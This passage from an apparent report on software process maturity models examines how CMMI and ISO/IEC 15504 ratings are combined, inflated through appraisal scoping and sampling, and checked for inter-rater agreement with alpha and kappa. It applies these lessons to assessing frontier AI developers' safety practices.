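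Assessors often look at several projects and have to combine the projects' ratings before working out a level. In a draft guideline for assessors, VDA QMC (2026) recommends coding the four ratings as 0, 1, 2 and 3, taking the mean across projects and rounding it to the nearest rating. This treats an ordinal scale as if it had equal steps. The percentage bands for the ratings give this some support, since their midpoints are roughly evenly spaced at 7.5, 32.5, 67.5 and 92.5. Using those midpoints instead of 0 to 3 gives the same final rating in all six of the guideline's worked examples.

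A more serious problem is that a high rating on one project can offset a low rating on another. The guideline lets assessors weight projects by factors such as size or share of revenue. In one of its examples, a project with 30 per cent of the weight is rated "not achieved", a second with 20 per cent "partially achieved" and a third with 50 per cent "fully achieved". The weighted mean is 1.7, which rounds to "largely achieved", and that rating on the Level 1 attribute is enough to reach Level 1. For an AI developer, the projects might be its last three models. A company that did almost no testing on one of them could still get credit for performing the process, even if that model was the dangerous one.

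### One weak area: developers A and B

Suppose assessors give two developers a level from 1 to 4 in three areas: testing for dangerous abilities, safeguards on released models, and security of the model weights. Developer A scores 4, 4 and 1, and Developer B scores 3, 3 and 2.

| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 2.67 | A |
| Median | 4 | 3 | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | B |
| Mean with levels 1 to 4 recoded as 0, 3, 4 and 4.5 | 3.00 | 3.67 | B |

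The recoding keeps the levels in order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer the old numbers to the new ones. A has the higher mean only if its lead in two areas, from 3 to 4 in each, is worth more than B's lead in one area, from 1 to 2. Perhaps any competent thief could copy the weights at Level 1 security and Level 2 would stop most of them, while moving from 3 to 4 in testing only adds statistics on how often the tests miss something. In that case, the recoded mean is the more accurate comparison of A and B.

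Renumbering the levels without changing their order doesn't affect how developers rank by median or by minimum rating, but the two rules put different developers first. Avoiding averages therefore still leaves a choice of rule, which depends on how the areas work together to prevent harm.

Anyone who ranks developers by their mean rating across areas assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another at a fixed rate. That is reasonable if the areas address separate harms of similar size. For example, a developer that guards well against cyberattacks but badly against biological weapons has still prevented some harm.

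Using the minimum assumes that the weakest area determines the outcome. This fits A quite well, because someone who steals A's weights can run the model without A's Level 4 safeguards. But some protections work as successive layers, any of which can stop an accident. If a monitor catches a dangerous request that a filter missed, the minimum would understate how safe the developer is.

Using the minimum also gives a developer with ratings of 4, 4 and 1 the same grade as one with 1, 1 and 1, and neither gets credit for improvement until it improves its weakest area. It magnifies assessors' mistakes too. Suppose an organisation satisfies all 18 areas of the CMM, and assessors wrongly fail each area one time in twenty, independently. The organisation would get the Level 5 it deserves only about 40 per cent of the time, whereas the same mistakes would barely change an average.

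Using the minimum also requires levels to be comparable between areas. If Level 2 security is harder to achieve than Level 3 testing, or matters more, then B's lowest level may not be in its weakest area. ISO/IEC 15504 helps by using the same capability scale for every process. But the scale describes how well staff manage a process, and two equally well-managed processes can differ greatly in how much they matter for safety.

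### Is maturity one thing?

Researchers have tested whether an organisation's practices improve together by using principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of ratings that tend to rise and fall together. If maturity were a single trait, nearly all the ratings would fall into one group.

El Emam and Goldenson reviewed two studies of the CMM, and in both the items fell into several groups rather than one. Bill Curtis asked many people in three organisations whether their organisation met the goals of the Level 2 and Level 3 areas. He found seven groups, with names such as "planfulness" and "coordinated commitments", and several combined goals from different areas. Clark collected data from 50 organisations on how often they carried out the practices in 13 areas. El Emam and Goldenson analysed these data and found three groups, one of which consisted almost entirely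 of managing subcontractors. Quality assurance, configuration management and training formed three separate groups in Curtis's results but belonged to the same group in Clark's.

The two studies are good evidence against a single dimension of maturity, but their results disagree too much to show what the real dimensions are. Their questions also differed, and Curtis compared individuals while Clark compared organisations, which is the better design for this purpose.

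The results for ISO/IEC 15504 are more consistent. In *The Internal Consistency of the ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Software Process Capability Scale*, El Emam (1998) found that the attributes formed two dimensions. He called the one for Levels 1 to 3 process implementation and the one for Levels 4 and 5 quantitative process management. Jung and Goldenson report that a later analysis of 691 assessed processes also found two dimensions. Running a process in an orderly way and controlling it with statistics therefore seem to be different abilities, but a scale from 0 to 5 ranks them as if the second were simply more of the first.

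Jung and Goldenson's own study used full CMM appraisals from 2000 to 2002. They found three dimensions: the Level 2 areas, the Level 3 areas, and the areas of Levels 4 and 5 together. They took this as support for the structure of the CMM, and their dimensions match the levels much better than those found in the earlier studies. But an organisation that wants Level 3 has a strong reason to adopt all the Level 3 practices at once, because it gets no credit for adopting only some. Ratings for those areas would then rise together because the CMM's makers put them on the same level, even if the areas had little else in common.

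### Cronbach's alpha

Studies of these scales usually report internal consistency, which is how closely the items on a scale go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with N items, it is

α = N/(N − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, some organisations score high on most items and others score low on most, so the variance of the total is much larger than that sum. In an example from El Emam and Goldenson, the variances of five items add up to 15.81 and the total score has a variance of 53.95, so alpha is 1.25 × (1 − 15.81/53.95), or 0.88.

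By the cited convention, an alpha of 0.7 is enough in early research, 0.8 is enough in basic research, and 0.9 is the minimum for important decisions. For ISO/IEC 15504, alpha was 0.89 for the five attributes up to Level 3 and 0.90 for the four attributes of Levels 4 and 5. Both values are good, with the first just below the strictest threshold and the second meeting it.

Alpha values are also easy to misread, because alpha assumes that a scale has one dimension and a high value doesn't prove that it does. For example, ten items might form two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 between items in the same group and none between the groups. The scale would measure two unrelated things, yet its alpha would be 0.85. So it was right to calculate alpha separately for each dimension of ISO/IEC 15504.

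Alpha also goes up when a scale has more items of the same kind. The questionnaire that Humphrey and his colleagues published in 1987 has 85 questions and an alpha of 0.94. El Emam and Goldenson's figures give an alpha of 0.84 for a version with 26 questions. SaferAI's 65 criteria for AI safety frameworks would probably have a high alpha for this reason alone.

A high alpha can also come from very little variation between organisations. Of the appraisals that Jung and Goldenson analysed, 78 covered all five levels, and in those the alpha for the Level 2 areas was 1, the highest possible value. Only one of the 78 organisations was at Level 1, and it failed every Level 2 area. The others had satisfied all of these areas by definition, so the alpha of 1 depends on that one organisation. There are only about a dozen frontier AI developers, so any alpha for their ratings could similarly depend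 on one or two companies.

### Stages that may not exist

Even if practices did rise together, organisations might not go through the stages in a model. Nolan's stage hypothesis failed even though its stages were plausible. He divided an S-shaped curve of computing budgets at its bends into four stages, which he called initiation, contagion, control and integration. He and his colleagues later expanded these to six and added advice for managers. Even after most tests had gone against the hypothesis, some writers defended it as a useful way to organise research, or as essentially right but in need of refinement.

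Humphrey's levels did badly in a similar test. El Emam and Goldenson describe a study that checked whether organisations answered yes to the questions for levels they had passed and no to those for levels they hadn't reached. The answers didn't follow the expected order, which the researchers called "arbitrary" and "unsupported". They worked out a different order from the data, but their sample included unsuccessful organisations, so nobody knows whether the new order leads to success or failure.

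Managers still like having an order for making improvements. In one survey of people whose organisations had undergone CMM appraisals, more than 80 per cent said that the model gave valuable direction about what to improve first. An order can help a company decide what to do next even if other orders would also work. But a regulator that used the same order to compare two companies would unfairly give a lower grade to one that took a different but equally good route.

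### What the designer has to choose

Maturity models traditionally have five levels, but one for AI developers may need fewer. El Emam's two dimensions suggest that the top two levels measure something different from the lower three, and few developers could have good statistics on safety processes that they have used for only a handful of AI models. If assessors can't tell five levels apart, it would be better to use three that they can. However, having fewer levels makes each one wider, so progress is harder to see. In the CMM data that El Emam and Goldenson report, organisations took a median of 25 months to move from Level 1 to Level 2, and another 25 to reach Level 3. An AI developer may release several models in that time.

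Individual practices can be rated on a finer scale than the levels. Jung and Goldenson cite a simulation in which reliability improved as the number of rating categories rose from two to five, and fell with more than five. They also report that reducing the four categories of ISO/IEC 15504 to three or two didn't improve its internal consistency. Four or five categories therefore seem about right.

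Each category also needs an anchor, a description of the evidence that earns it. VDA QMC's scale has an optional refinement that splits "largely achieved" into an upper and a lower half. The anchors for the two halves differ only in whether the process may have "some" weaknesses or "many", so assessors will draw the line in different places. An anchor such as "staff ran the full set of tests on every model released in the past year" leaves much less room for disagreement. The draft guideline also has rules that cap a rating when something specific is missing, such as possible side effects in an analysis of a proposed change. A similar rule could deny the top rating for testing to any developer that released a model before the tests were finished.

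The designer should work out how each kind of harm could happen before choosing between a minimum and an average. A minimum is better for areas where weakness in one would defeat the others, as poor security defeats safeguards. An average is easier to defend for areas that deal with separate harms, but only if the ranking stays the same under other reasonable spacings of the levels. Many areas won't fit either description.

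A profile avoids most of these difficulties, and El Emam and Goldenson thought that separate measures for separate dimensions might be more reliable and valid than a single universal one. ISO/IEC 33003 (ISO, 2015), which sets requirements for designing such scales, treats capability and safety as different characteristics of a process, so a designer shouldn't assume that one grade covers both. Buyers and regulators will often want a single grade anyway, because they have to decide whom to hire or inspect first. If they get one, the profile should come with it, so that they can at least see from A's 4, 4 and 1 that they should start with security.

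## How an appraisal is carried out and how levels become inflated

The level depends on what the assessors saw, however well the rule for combining ratings is designed. In most appraisals the organisation influences what they see, because it pays for the appraisal and helps decide which of its offices they will examine. Level inflation means that levels rise without a matching improvement in practice, or start out higher than practice justifies. This can happen without anyone lying, because an organisation that shows only its best work can get a level that is accurate for that work but far too high for the rest.

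CMMI Institute has three main kinds of appraisal. A benchmark appraisal produces a level that is valid for three years, a sustainment appraisal extends that by two years, and an evaluation appraisal is a less formal check that produces no rating. The benchmark appraisal grew out of SCAMPI, the method described in the Software Engineering Institute's *Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI), Version 1.1* (2001). In both methods the appraisers agree a plan, examine documents and interview staff, and then rate and report. The biggest difference is that CMMI Institute's computer system has picked the projects at random since January 2019, whereas appraisers and their clients used to choose them.

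### Defining the unit

Every appraisal has a sponsor, someone with the authority to commit the organisation. All sponsors must sign CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal* (2025), an agreement under which they hire a licensed firm to carry out the appraisal, pay for it, and work with the lead appraiser to define the organisational unit to be appraised. The unit can be a whole company, a division or one office, and the level applies only to that unit.

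A company can therefore have a small, well-run unit appraised and let customers think the level covers the whole company. In a speech quoted in Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* (2002), Lloyd Mosemann, a former Air Force official who had moved to a large contractor, said that virtually every large defence contractor could claim at least one organisation at Level 4 or above, but that less mature organisations were still writing most defence software. He blamed programme managers for not insisting that the part of the company doing the work be at Level 3. The organisations that Route Fifty listed as claiming Level 5 included Hewlett-Packard's eSolutions Center in India and Keane, a Boston company, for its work in India. A buyer could not judge either company's American programmers from these entries.

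A buyer can spot this by comparing the company's advertising with the disclosure statement, in which the lead appraiser and the sponsor state what the appraisal covered. Early disclosure statements were little help. *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, 2007), by four Defense Department officials and analysts, reported that it was often unclear which unit of a large corporation had earned the level. Since late 2006 the statement has had to name the unit and its projects.

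Companies have a reason to want flexibility in the wording of their appraisal statements. In a blog post, *Can I Update My Appraisal Results After Submission to the SEI?* (2008), an appraiser describes a call from a client who was bidding for a contract that required Level 3 for a particular type of product. The client's appraisal had covered a different type, so he asked whether he could reword the project descriptions. The appraiser told him that nobody could change the statement after both parties had signed and submitted it. This is a single anecdote, but ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) still warns buyers that "an unrelated portion of the organization may have received the appraisal", and offers them a contract clause that rules out results from unrelated divisions.

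### Choosing the projects

Appraisers look at only a few projects. The Software Engineering Institute (2005) counted 977 SCAMPI appraisals between April 2002 and August 2005, covering 3,686 projects, an average of just under four per appraisal. With so few, including or leaving out one bad project can change the result.

SCAMPI at first left the choice of projects largely to the people involved. The Business Transformation Institute, a consultancy, complained in a presentation that the method document "does not give us much advice" on constructing a representative sample. In another presentation from the same firm, Moore warned that a poor choice would make people suspect the organisation of including only good projects or leaving out bad ones. The Defense Department did suspect this, and Mark Schaeffer, who was responsible for its sponsorship of CMMI, told a conference that sampling was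 inconsistent and "influenced by appraised organization" (Schaeffer (2006), in *Achieving the Vision*). The next version, SCAMPI 1.2, required the lead appraiser to certify that the projects were representative. It also required the disclosure statement to list the projects left out, with reasons, so buyers had something to check.

Random selection is a much stronger remedy, but the current rules still give the lead appraiser some choice. Under a second policy from 2025, also headed *CMMI Appraisal*, the lead appraiser can reject the first two random samples. The third is binding, although an appraiser who finds it unacceptable can open a new appraisal.

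Suppose a unit has ten projects, three of them badly run, and the appraisal will cover three. A single random sample misses all the bad projects 29 per cent of the time (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8). If the appraiser can reject two samples, and rejects any that includes a bad project, the chance of ending up with none rises to 64 per cent (1 − 0.71³). Real samples also specify which practice areas to examine, so the true odds will differ, but the option to reject samples could undo much of the benefit of drawing them at random. An appraiser may have a good reason to reject a sample, for example because a project's staff are away. CMMI Institute generates all the samples, so it could easily publish the number rejected for each appraisal.

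The system can also select projects only from the list it receives, so nobody will examine a project that the list omits. The best check is to compare the list with the unit's contracts or payroll. Sustainment appraisals sample only projects from the preceding benchmark appraisal, so they can show that those projects still follow the process, but not that newer ones do. An AI developer with only three or four recent models could avoid all these problems by having the assessors examine every model.

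### Documents and interviews

For each practice, the appraisal team looks for documents produced by the work and for "affirmations", in which staff confirm how they do the work. CMMI Institute makes the sponsor responsible for the authenticity of both. The documents must be the organisation's own work, and the people who produced them must have a current role in the process. CMMI Institute probably wrote this rule with consultants in mind, since they can sell the same procedures to many clients.

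It is harder to stop an organisation's own staff from writing documents just for the appraisal. The lead appraiser must request the random sample between 35 and 60 days before the examination begins. The staff may therefore know at least five weeks ahead which projects the team will examine, which is long enough to write minutes of meetings that never took place. Many such documents date from the weeks after the sample was drawn, and they tend to share wording across projects and have no corrections or comments. Assessors can look for all three signs if they have the original files and not just printed copies.

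Interviews are meant to catch procedures that exist only on paper, but an organisation can prepare for interviews too. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell and Saiedian, 2000) lists practices that distorted the grading of defence contractors, including coaching of staff, unsuitable sample projects, and contractors being deliberately vague on some points and very detailed on others. The article is better evidence that contractors used these tactics than of how many did.

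Coached staff tend to give similarly worded answers and to struggle when an assessor asks what they did on a particular day last month. But some preparation is harmless. An engineer may reread the procedure before an interview just because they are nervous.

To encourage honest answers, CMMI Institute forbids appraisal team members to reveal who told them what, or which project a finding concerns. This protects an engineer from a manager who isn't on the team, but gives less protection from colleagues who are. In 2006, the Defense Department's sponsors required the lead appraiser to be independent, but deliberately didn't extend the requirement to the rest of the team. The confidentiality rule also prevents buyers from learning from the findings which project was weak.

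### From ratings to a published level

The team members compare their evidence, agree on a rating for each practice by consensus, and derive the level from the ratings. Consensus can correct one person's mistake, but it also hides disagreement. In a borderline case, everyone on the team may have a reason to be generous, because the lead appraiser would like to be hired again and team members from the organisation want it to succeed. If teams are often generous in such cases, many more ratings will be just high enough to pass than just too low.

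Appraisers can also raise a level by leaving out practice areas. While SCAMPI was still in use, CMMI Institute reported that a growing number of lead appraisers were misreading a rule on coverage and in effect treating some practice areas as not applicable, although only the area on managing suppliers could be left out. Under the staged rule, an organisation can't fail an area that nobody rates, so this mistake can raise its level but can't lower it.

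An organisation that narrowly fails may get a second attempt, called an action plan reappraisal, which CMMI Institute says must take place within four months. That is a reasonable time for repairing a weakness in an existing practice, but it is too short to show that staff will keep up a new one under pressure.

At the end, the lead appraiser affirms that the disclosure statement is accurate and that the team followed the method, and the sponsor affirms the scope. CMMI Institute then reviews the record. The organisation can't use the level in advertising or a bid until CMMI Institute accepts it. After that, the sponsor decides whether to publish the result, so a disappointing one can stay private.

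Optional publication also makes outright forgery harder to catch. CMMI Institute's *False CMMI Certification* (2018) says that its staff "routinely" hear from people who have come across fake certificates, often while checking bids. Companies with no CMMI credentials had issued most of them. A buyer who can't find a bidder on the public site has good reason to be suspicious but no proof, since the bidder may have a valid level it chose not to publish. To verify the level, the buyer has to ask for the appraisal number and check it with CMMI Institute.

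### Who pays, and who demands a level

CMMI Institute tells sponsors and lead appraisers to avoid conflicts of interest or write down how they will manage them. But almost every appraisal involves a conflict, because the organisation chooses and pays the firm that grades it. An appraiser with a reputation for strictness could plausibly lose clients to a more lenient one. A good test of this would need data on individual appraisers, to check whether some nearly always award the level their client wanted and whether clients who fall short then switch to someone else.

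A buyer can pay for the appraisal instead of the contractor. In 2011, California's courts wanted to know whether Deloitte had used a proper process to build their new case management system. As California Courts (2011) explains, they chose the appraisers and asked for the most rigorous type of SCAMPI appraisal, with CMMI Level 3 as the benchmark. Integrated System Diagnostics' *Appraisal Report* (2011), which the courts put on their website, covers Deloitte's work for them rather than a unit that Deloitte chose. Deloitte therefore chose neither the appraisers nor the work to be appraised, which removed two of the main opportunities for inflation. But the courts ordered the appraisal after Deloitte had done the work, too late to help them choose a contractor.

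More often, the buyer demands a level and leaves the bidder to get it. In an October 1999 memo, Jacques Gansler, the US under secretary of defence for acquisition, made full compliance with CMM Level 3 the department's goal for software contractors on its largest programmes. A contractor that fell short could still win the contract if it presented a plan for reducing the risk, and the evaluation had to cover the business unit that would do the work. These conditions were sensible, but the memo also made Level 3 worth a great deal of money. ISACA reprints the memo in its handbook for buyers, with a sample clause requiring that a bidder "already be or reach" Level 3 by the time of the award.

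A bidder with a fixed deadline for reaching Level 3 has a strong reason to look for shortcuts. Even if it takes none, it may do only what the contract requires. Schaeffer (2004), in *DoD Systems Engineering and CMMI*, complained that the Department of Defense and its partners had created "level-mania" rather than continuous improvement. Some organisations stopped at whatever level customers expected, and others let their practices decay after reaching it. He wanted buyers to use profiles of capability levels instead.

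According to Schaeffer and colleagues, by 2007 the department had no policy requiring any CMMI level, but its programme offices kept putting levels in their requests for bids. ISACA still encourages them to do so, but it earns money from CMMI.

### The dispute over grading bidders

Critics objected to these grades long before CMMI. The government graded bidders through a software capability evaluation, which used the questionnaire that Humphrey and his colleagues published in 1987. Bollinger and McGowan examined the grading method, especially its statistical reliability, in *A critical look at software capability evaluations* (1991). They concluded that the flaws were so fundamental that the government should abandon the system instead of trying to repair it. In a 2009 retrospective with the same title, they called 85 yes-or-no answers an "astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could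 bar a company from federal contracts. The 85 questions had to separate five levels, an average of about 21 questions for each step between levels, so a few generous answers could affect a company's grade.

Humphrey and Curtis (1991), two of the people behind the CMM, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Comments on 'a critical look'*. They argued that the critics had misunderstood how evaluators used the grades, because the Software Engineering Institute told evaluators not to base their contract award recommendations on maturity levels. They also disputed the critics' account of the statistics and of how evaluations worked in practice. Curtis later added that the CMM was not originally devised to evaluate bidders.

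The reply is a fair account of what the institute intended, but an instruction to evaluators doesn't bind the officials who write the contracts, and eight years later Gansler's memo made a particular level the goal. The critics were largely right about how people would use the grades. Their conclusion that the whole system should be abandoned has held up less well. Later appraisal methods replaced the bare questionnaire with documents and interviews for each practice, and by 2009 Bollinger and McGowan themselves described CMMI as the best current answer to the question of which practices are necessary, though not sufficient, for important software.

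### What the Defense Department found

The most serious complaints came from the department that had paid for these models. Schaeffer and colleagues list the problems its sponsors wanted to fix, starting with suppliers that worked at lower levels than they had achieved in a formal appraisal. Some suppliers didn't use their appraised processes on new projects, or stopped applying them consistently after winning the contract. Another problem was that a supplier's level never expired.

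The list came from a workshop with industry in 2005 and a government review in 2006. Both record the views of experienced people but contain no count of inflated levels. The department then asked the Defense Contract Management Agency, which monitors its contractors, to collect data from individual programmes. In the first round, described by Schaeffer, 77 per cent of programmes found that the supplier was following its own process with only minor lapses. Schaeffer (2007), in *CMMI*, reports that the figure was 85 per cent a year later.

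Those figures look much better than the complaints would suggest. Both could be accurate, since a supplier may faithfully follow a process that isn't as good as its level implies. For example, the appraised unit might use statistics to control its work while the team on the contract follows a simpler procedure it wrote for itself. Schedule was the main reason for departing from the process. Humphrey's test for a Level 1 organisation was how it behaved under deadline pressure, so these lapses may matter more than their number suggests.

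The data were also rough, partly because many of the answers were the opinions of local officials. When a supplier had more than one level, the agency recorded only the highest, so a company at Level 5 for software and Level 3 for systems engineering counted as Level 5. This helps explain why 74 of the 142 programmes in the 2007 data had a supplier that claimed Level 5. The agency also found no link between levels and cost performance, but that isn't evidence of inflation on its own, because even an accurate level could fail to predict costs.

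The evidence is clearer for Levels 4 and 5, where appraisers had been applying different standards. An organisation at these levels is supposed to use statistics to control the processes that matter most to its business. Schaeffer and colleagues report that some organisations had applied statistics to a single subprocess and others had tried to apply them to everything; the model's makers intended neither. An AI developer could likewise keep excellent statistics on how quickly it answers customers' complaints and none on how often its tests miss a dangerous ability.

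Much of this was probably honest confusion, since one of the problems the department listed was that CMMI didn't properly define high maturity. The Software Engineering Institute responded with a course and oral examinations for appraisers who wanted to award the top two levels. Even so, CMMI Institute later found high-maturity appraisals in which the people assigned to judge the statistical practices didn't meet its experience requirements. A Level 5 awarded before these changes may reveal almost nothing about how an organisation used statistics. It is still worth a buyer asking which processes a Level 5 supplier controls statistically.

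### Inflation, improvement and selective publication

Reported levels rose quickly in the 1990s. According to Route Fifty, only one organisation had reached Level 5 in 1993, when the Software Engineering Institute's survey of appraisal results covered 156 organisations. By 2002 the survey covered 1,638, and 86 organisations claimed Level 5. If all 86 were in the survey, the share at Level 5 rose from under 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. The institute didn't vouch for these claims, saying it could at most confirm that an authorised assessor and a trained team had carried out an assessment.

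Some of this increase may be inflation, but organisations may also have improved. Nine years is long enough for that, since each of the first two moves up a level took a median of about two years. The mix of organisations also changed, with government bodies and their contractors falling from 65 per cent of the survey in 1993 to 31 per cent in 2002. Many of the newcomers may already have been at a high level when they were first appraised.

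Selective publication can produce the same pattern without any change in practice. Suppose assessors appraise 100 firms each year and always put 50 of them at Level 3 or above. If every firm publishes its result in the first year, but only those 50 do so in the second, the published share at Level 3 or above rises from 50 to 100 per cent. Nextgov's *Integrators aim high on software methodology* (1999) reported that not every company published its result, and that several had recently announced reaching Level 5.

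Different data would separate the three causes:

| Data | Real improvement | Selective publication | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results, published or not | Levels rise | Levels stay the same | Levels rise |
| Repeated appraisals of the same unit | Levels rise over several years | Levels stay the same | Levels rise, often just before a bid |
| A new appraisal by a team that the buyer pays, with different projects | Confirms the level | Confirms the level | Gives a lower level |

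The first kind of data exists. The Software Engineering Institute received results from its authorised assessors but kept them confidential, and CMMI Institute now reviews every official appraisal. Either could have compared the levels in its full records with those organisations chose to make public. Outside researchers usually have only the public results. Campo (2012), for example, relied entirely on the institute's public site to study how appraisers used the sampling rules in a new version of SCAMPI. Public results are adequate for studying how appraisers apply the rules, but researchers can't learn from them what the unpublished appraisals were like.

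In the Software Engineering Institute's 2005 figures, only 86 of 878 organisations had been through a second SCAMPI appraisal, partly because the method was just over three years old. Repeat appraisals should be common now, because levels expire and many organisations renew them. CMMI Institute's *Prior Appraisals* (2018) explains how lead appraisers can link a new appraisal to earlier ones of the same unit, which builds up a history of the unit's levels.

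These histories can rule out selective publication, but they can't distinguish improvement from inflation, since the level rises in both cases. The timing of the rise can help to tell them apart. A unit that moves up one level every two years has probably improved, while one that gains two levels in the six months before a bid needs closer examination. A large cluster of organisations at exactly Level 3 would be weaker evidence of inflation, because organisations that honestly reach the level their customers require and then stop would produce the same cluster.

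Only a new appraisal, with independently chosen projects and paid for by someone else, can settle whether a particular organisation's level is inflated. Reappraising every organisation would be expensive, but reappraising a random sample of fifty published levels would give a rough estimate of how common inflation is. The estimate would have to allow for ordinary disagreement between appraisers, since two honest teams won't always reach the same level.

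### Whether the remedies worked

Most of the remedies date from SCAMPI 1.2 in 2006 or from the new method in 2019, and some are bound to have an effect. Levels now expire, so a company can't advertise a ten-year-old result, but its practices can still decay for almost three years before the next appraisal. A business unit's own staff can no longer lead the appraisal that gives it a level, although the 2006 rule, as Schaeffer described it, didn't exclude someone from another part of the same company.

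Certification and quality review depend on how well people carry them out. According to CMMI Institute's *CMMI Certification* (2025), aspiring lead appraisers must run a benchmark appraisal under observation. Hayes (2007), in *Appraisal Program Quality Report*, promised appraisers a decision within 30 days of submitting a record for review. Reviewers can notice a missing practice area or an unqualified team from the record, as CMMI Institute's staff did, but they are unlikely to notice coached interviewees or minutes written shortly before the appraisal. Audits are better at catching these problems because auditors can see the original documents and question the interviewees. CMMI Institute audits some appraisals at random and others for cause. The Software Engineering Institute also had a hotline for reporting ethical problems, according to *Strengthening SCAMPI Credibility* (Hayes, 2006).

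Under its policies, CMMI Institute can send a warning, reject an appraisal, remove a published level from its site, or suspend or permanently cancel an appraiser's credentials. The policies don't include figures on how often it has done any of these things. Without knowing how many audits it has done and how many levels it has withdrawn, outsiders can't tell whether inflation is rare or whether CMMI Institute rarely finds it.

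Two Defense Department surveys come closest to a comparison before and after a reform. The share of programmes with only minor lapses rose from 77 per cent in the first to 85 per cent in the second, while SCAMPI 1.2 was coming into use. But the first survey covered 30 programmes and the second up to 142, so the change in the sample could easily explain the increase. Many of the suppliers must also still have had levels from the older method.

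The evidence from quality reviews is mixed too. CMMI Institute's *Ensuring Accuracy in Organizational Scoping* says that a growing number of submitted appraisals needed corrections to their description of the unit. CMMI Institute evidently caught these errors, some of them surely clerical, before publication. The increase could mean that appraisers were getting more careless, that reviewers were getting stricter, or just that there were more appraisals.

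The switch to random samples in 2019 would allow a much better test. If organisations had been getting higher levels by choosing their best projects, some of them should have dropped a level, or needed a second attempt, at their first appraisal under the new rules. The model changed at about the same time, so simply comparing results from before and after 2019 would mix the two effects. However, units with only two or three projects had little to gain from choosing among them, and the new model affected these units as much as larger ones. If large units had more trouble than small ones at their first appraisal under the new rules, hand-picked projects would be a likely reason. CMMI Institute has the histories needed for this comparison but doesn't seem to have published one.

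## How far independent raters agree

Two honest assessors who see the same evidence can rate it differently. If that happens often, an organisation's level depends partly on who assessed it. Most of the evidence on this comes from the SPICE trials of the 1990s, in which researchers tested drafts of ISO/IEC 15504 on real software organisations.

### What the studies test

In the standard study, researchers divide an assessment team into two or more groups, often of one person each. All the groups attend the same interviews and read the same documents, and each rates the practices without consulting the others. The groups then compare ratings and negotiate a final set for the organisation, but the researchers analyse the independent ratings. Some appraisal methods have the whole team discuss its findings every evening, which would make the ratings less independent unless each group held its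 own discussion.

El Emam and Goldenson point out that this design tests the rating step, not a whole repeated appraisal. A second team starting from scratch would question different people and perhaps look at other projects, and either could change the ratings. In a shared interview, each group also hears the answers to questions that only the other group thought to ask. The researchers shared the interviews because interviewing everybody twice is expensive, and because staff might learn from the first interview what assessors want to hear. Waiting a year before the second round wouldn't solve the problem, because the organisation may have changed by then, possibly in response to the first appraisal.

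The trials therefore probably make appraisals look more reliable than they are. However, most of the groups were single assessors, and a team that pools its judgements should be more consistent than one person, although pooling can't make up for evidence that no one on the team saw.

### Kappa

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of ratings on which two groups agree. It is easy to understand but flattering, because two groups that rated at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

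κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often we would expect the groups to agree if each assigned its ratings at random, in the same proportions it actually used. Kappa is 1 when the groups always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that.

El Emam and Goldenson give an invented example in which two groups, X and Y, use the four ratings of ISO/IEC 15504. Each cell in the table shows the share of all ratings that fell into that combination of X's and Y's ratings.

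| | Y: fully | Y: largely | Y: partially | Y: not | Total for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X: fully** | 0.051 | 0.128 | 0.077 | 0 | 0.256 |
| **X: largely** | 0 | 0.128 | 0.230 | 0.026 | 0.384 |
| **X: partially** | 0 | 0.026 | 0.154 | 0.128 | 0.307 |
| **X: not** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| **Total for Y** | 0.051 | 0.282 | 0.461 | 0.205 | |

The groups agree in the four cells on the diagonal, which add up to 0.384. Chance agreement is the sum of four products, one for each rating, of X's total and Y's total for that rating. For "fully", the product is 0.256 × 0.051, or 0.013. The other three are 0.108, 0.142 and 0.010, so chance agreement is 0.273. Kappa is then (0.384 − 0.273) / (1 − 0.273), or 0.153, which is very low.

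The table shows why the groups disagree, which kappa doesn't. The proportions fit a set of 39 ratings. The groups disagree on 24 of them, and Y gives the lower rating in 23. Y's ratings are on average two-thirds of a category lower than X's, so most of the disagreement comes from a difference in standards and relatively little from confusion about individual practices. This difference would greatly affect the result, because reaching a level requires items to be rated at least largely achieved, and X rates 64 per cent of them that high while Y rates only 33 per cent.

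### Which disagreements count

Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "fully" and "largely" the same as one between "fully" and "not". Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of one category counts as 1, two categories as 4, and three as 9.

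In the example, disagreements of one category make up 0.512 of the ratings and disagreements of two categories 0.103, so the observed weighted total is 0.512 + 4 × 0.103, or about 0.92. The total expected by chance is 1.85. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.92/1.85, or about 0.50. With linear weights, which count disagreements of one, two and three categories as 1, 2 and 3, weighted kappa is 0.33.

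So the same 39 pairs of ratings give a kappa of 0.15, 0.33 or 0.50, depending on how disagreements are weighted. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, these values count as slight, fair and moderate agreement. A researcher who chose the weights after seeing the data could pick whichever label suited the conclusion, so anyone planning a study should fix the weights beforehand and publish the unweighted figure too. Weighting makes a difference in real data, too. *Interrater agreement in SPICE-based assessments* (El Emam, Goldenson and colleagues, 1996) describes the first SPICE study, in which agreement between two teams was at least moderate in each of two assessments and became "almost perfect" once the researchers took the severity of disagreements into account.

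El Emam and Goldenson complain that people have chosen weights for mathematical convenience and that none has a real meaning for process assessments. Deriving the weights from the rule that turns ratings into levels would be one way to give them a meaning. Under the ISO/IEC 15504 rule, an attribute fails whether it is "not" or "partially" achieved, so the choice between those ratings doesn't affect the level, but moving from "partially" to "largely" can change it. In the example, 36 per cent of the ratings fall on opposite sides of the line between "partially" and "largely", and that figure is more useful to a buyer than any of the three kappas.

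### When kappa misleads

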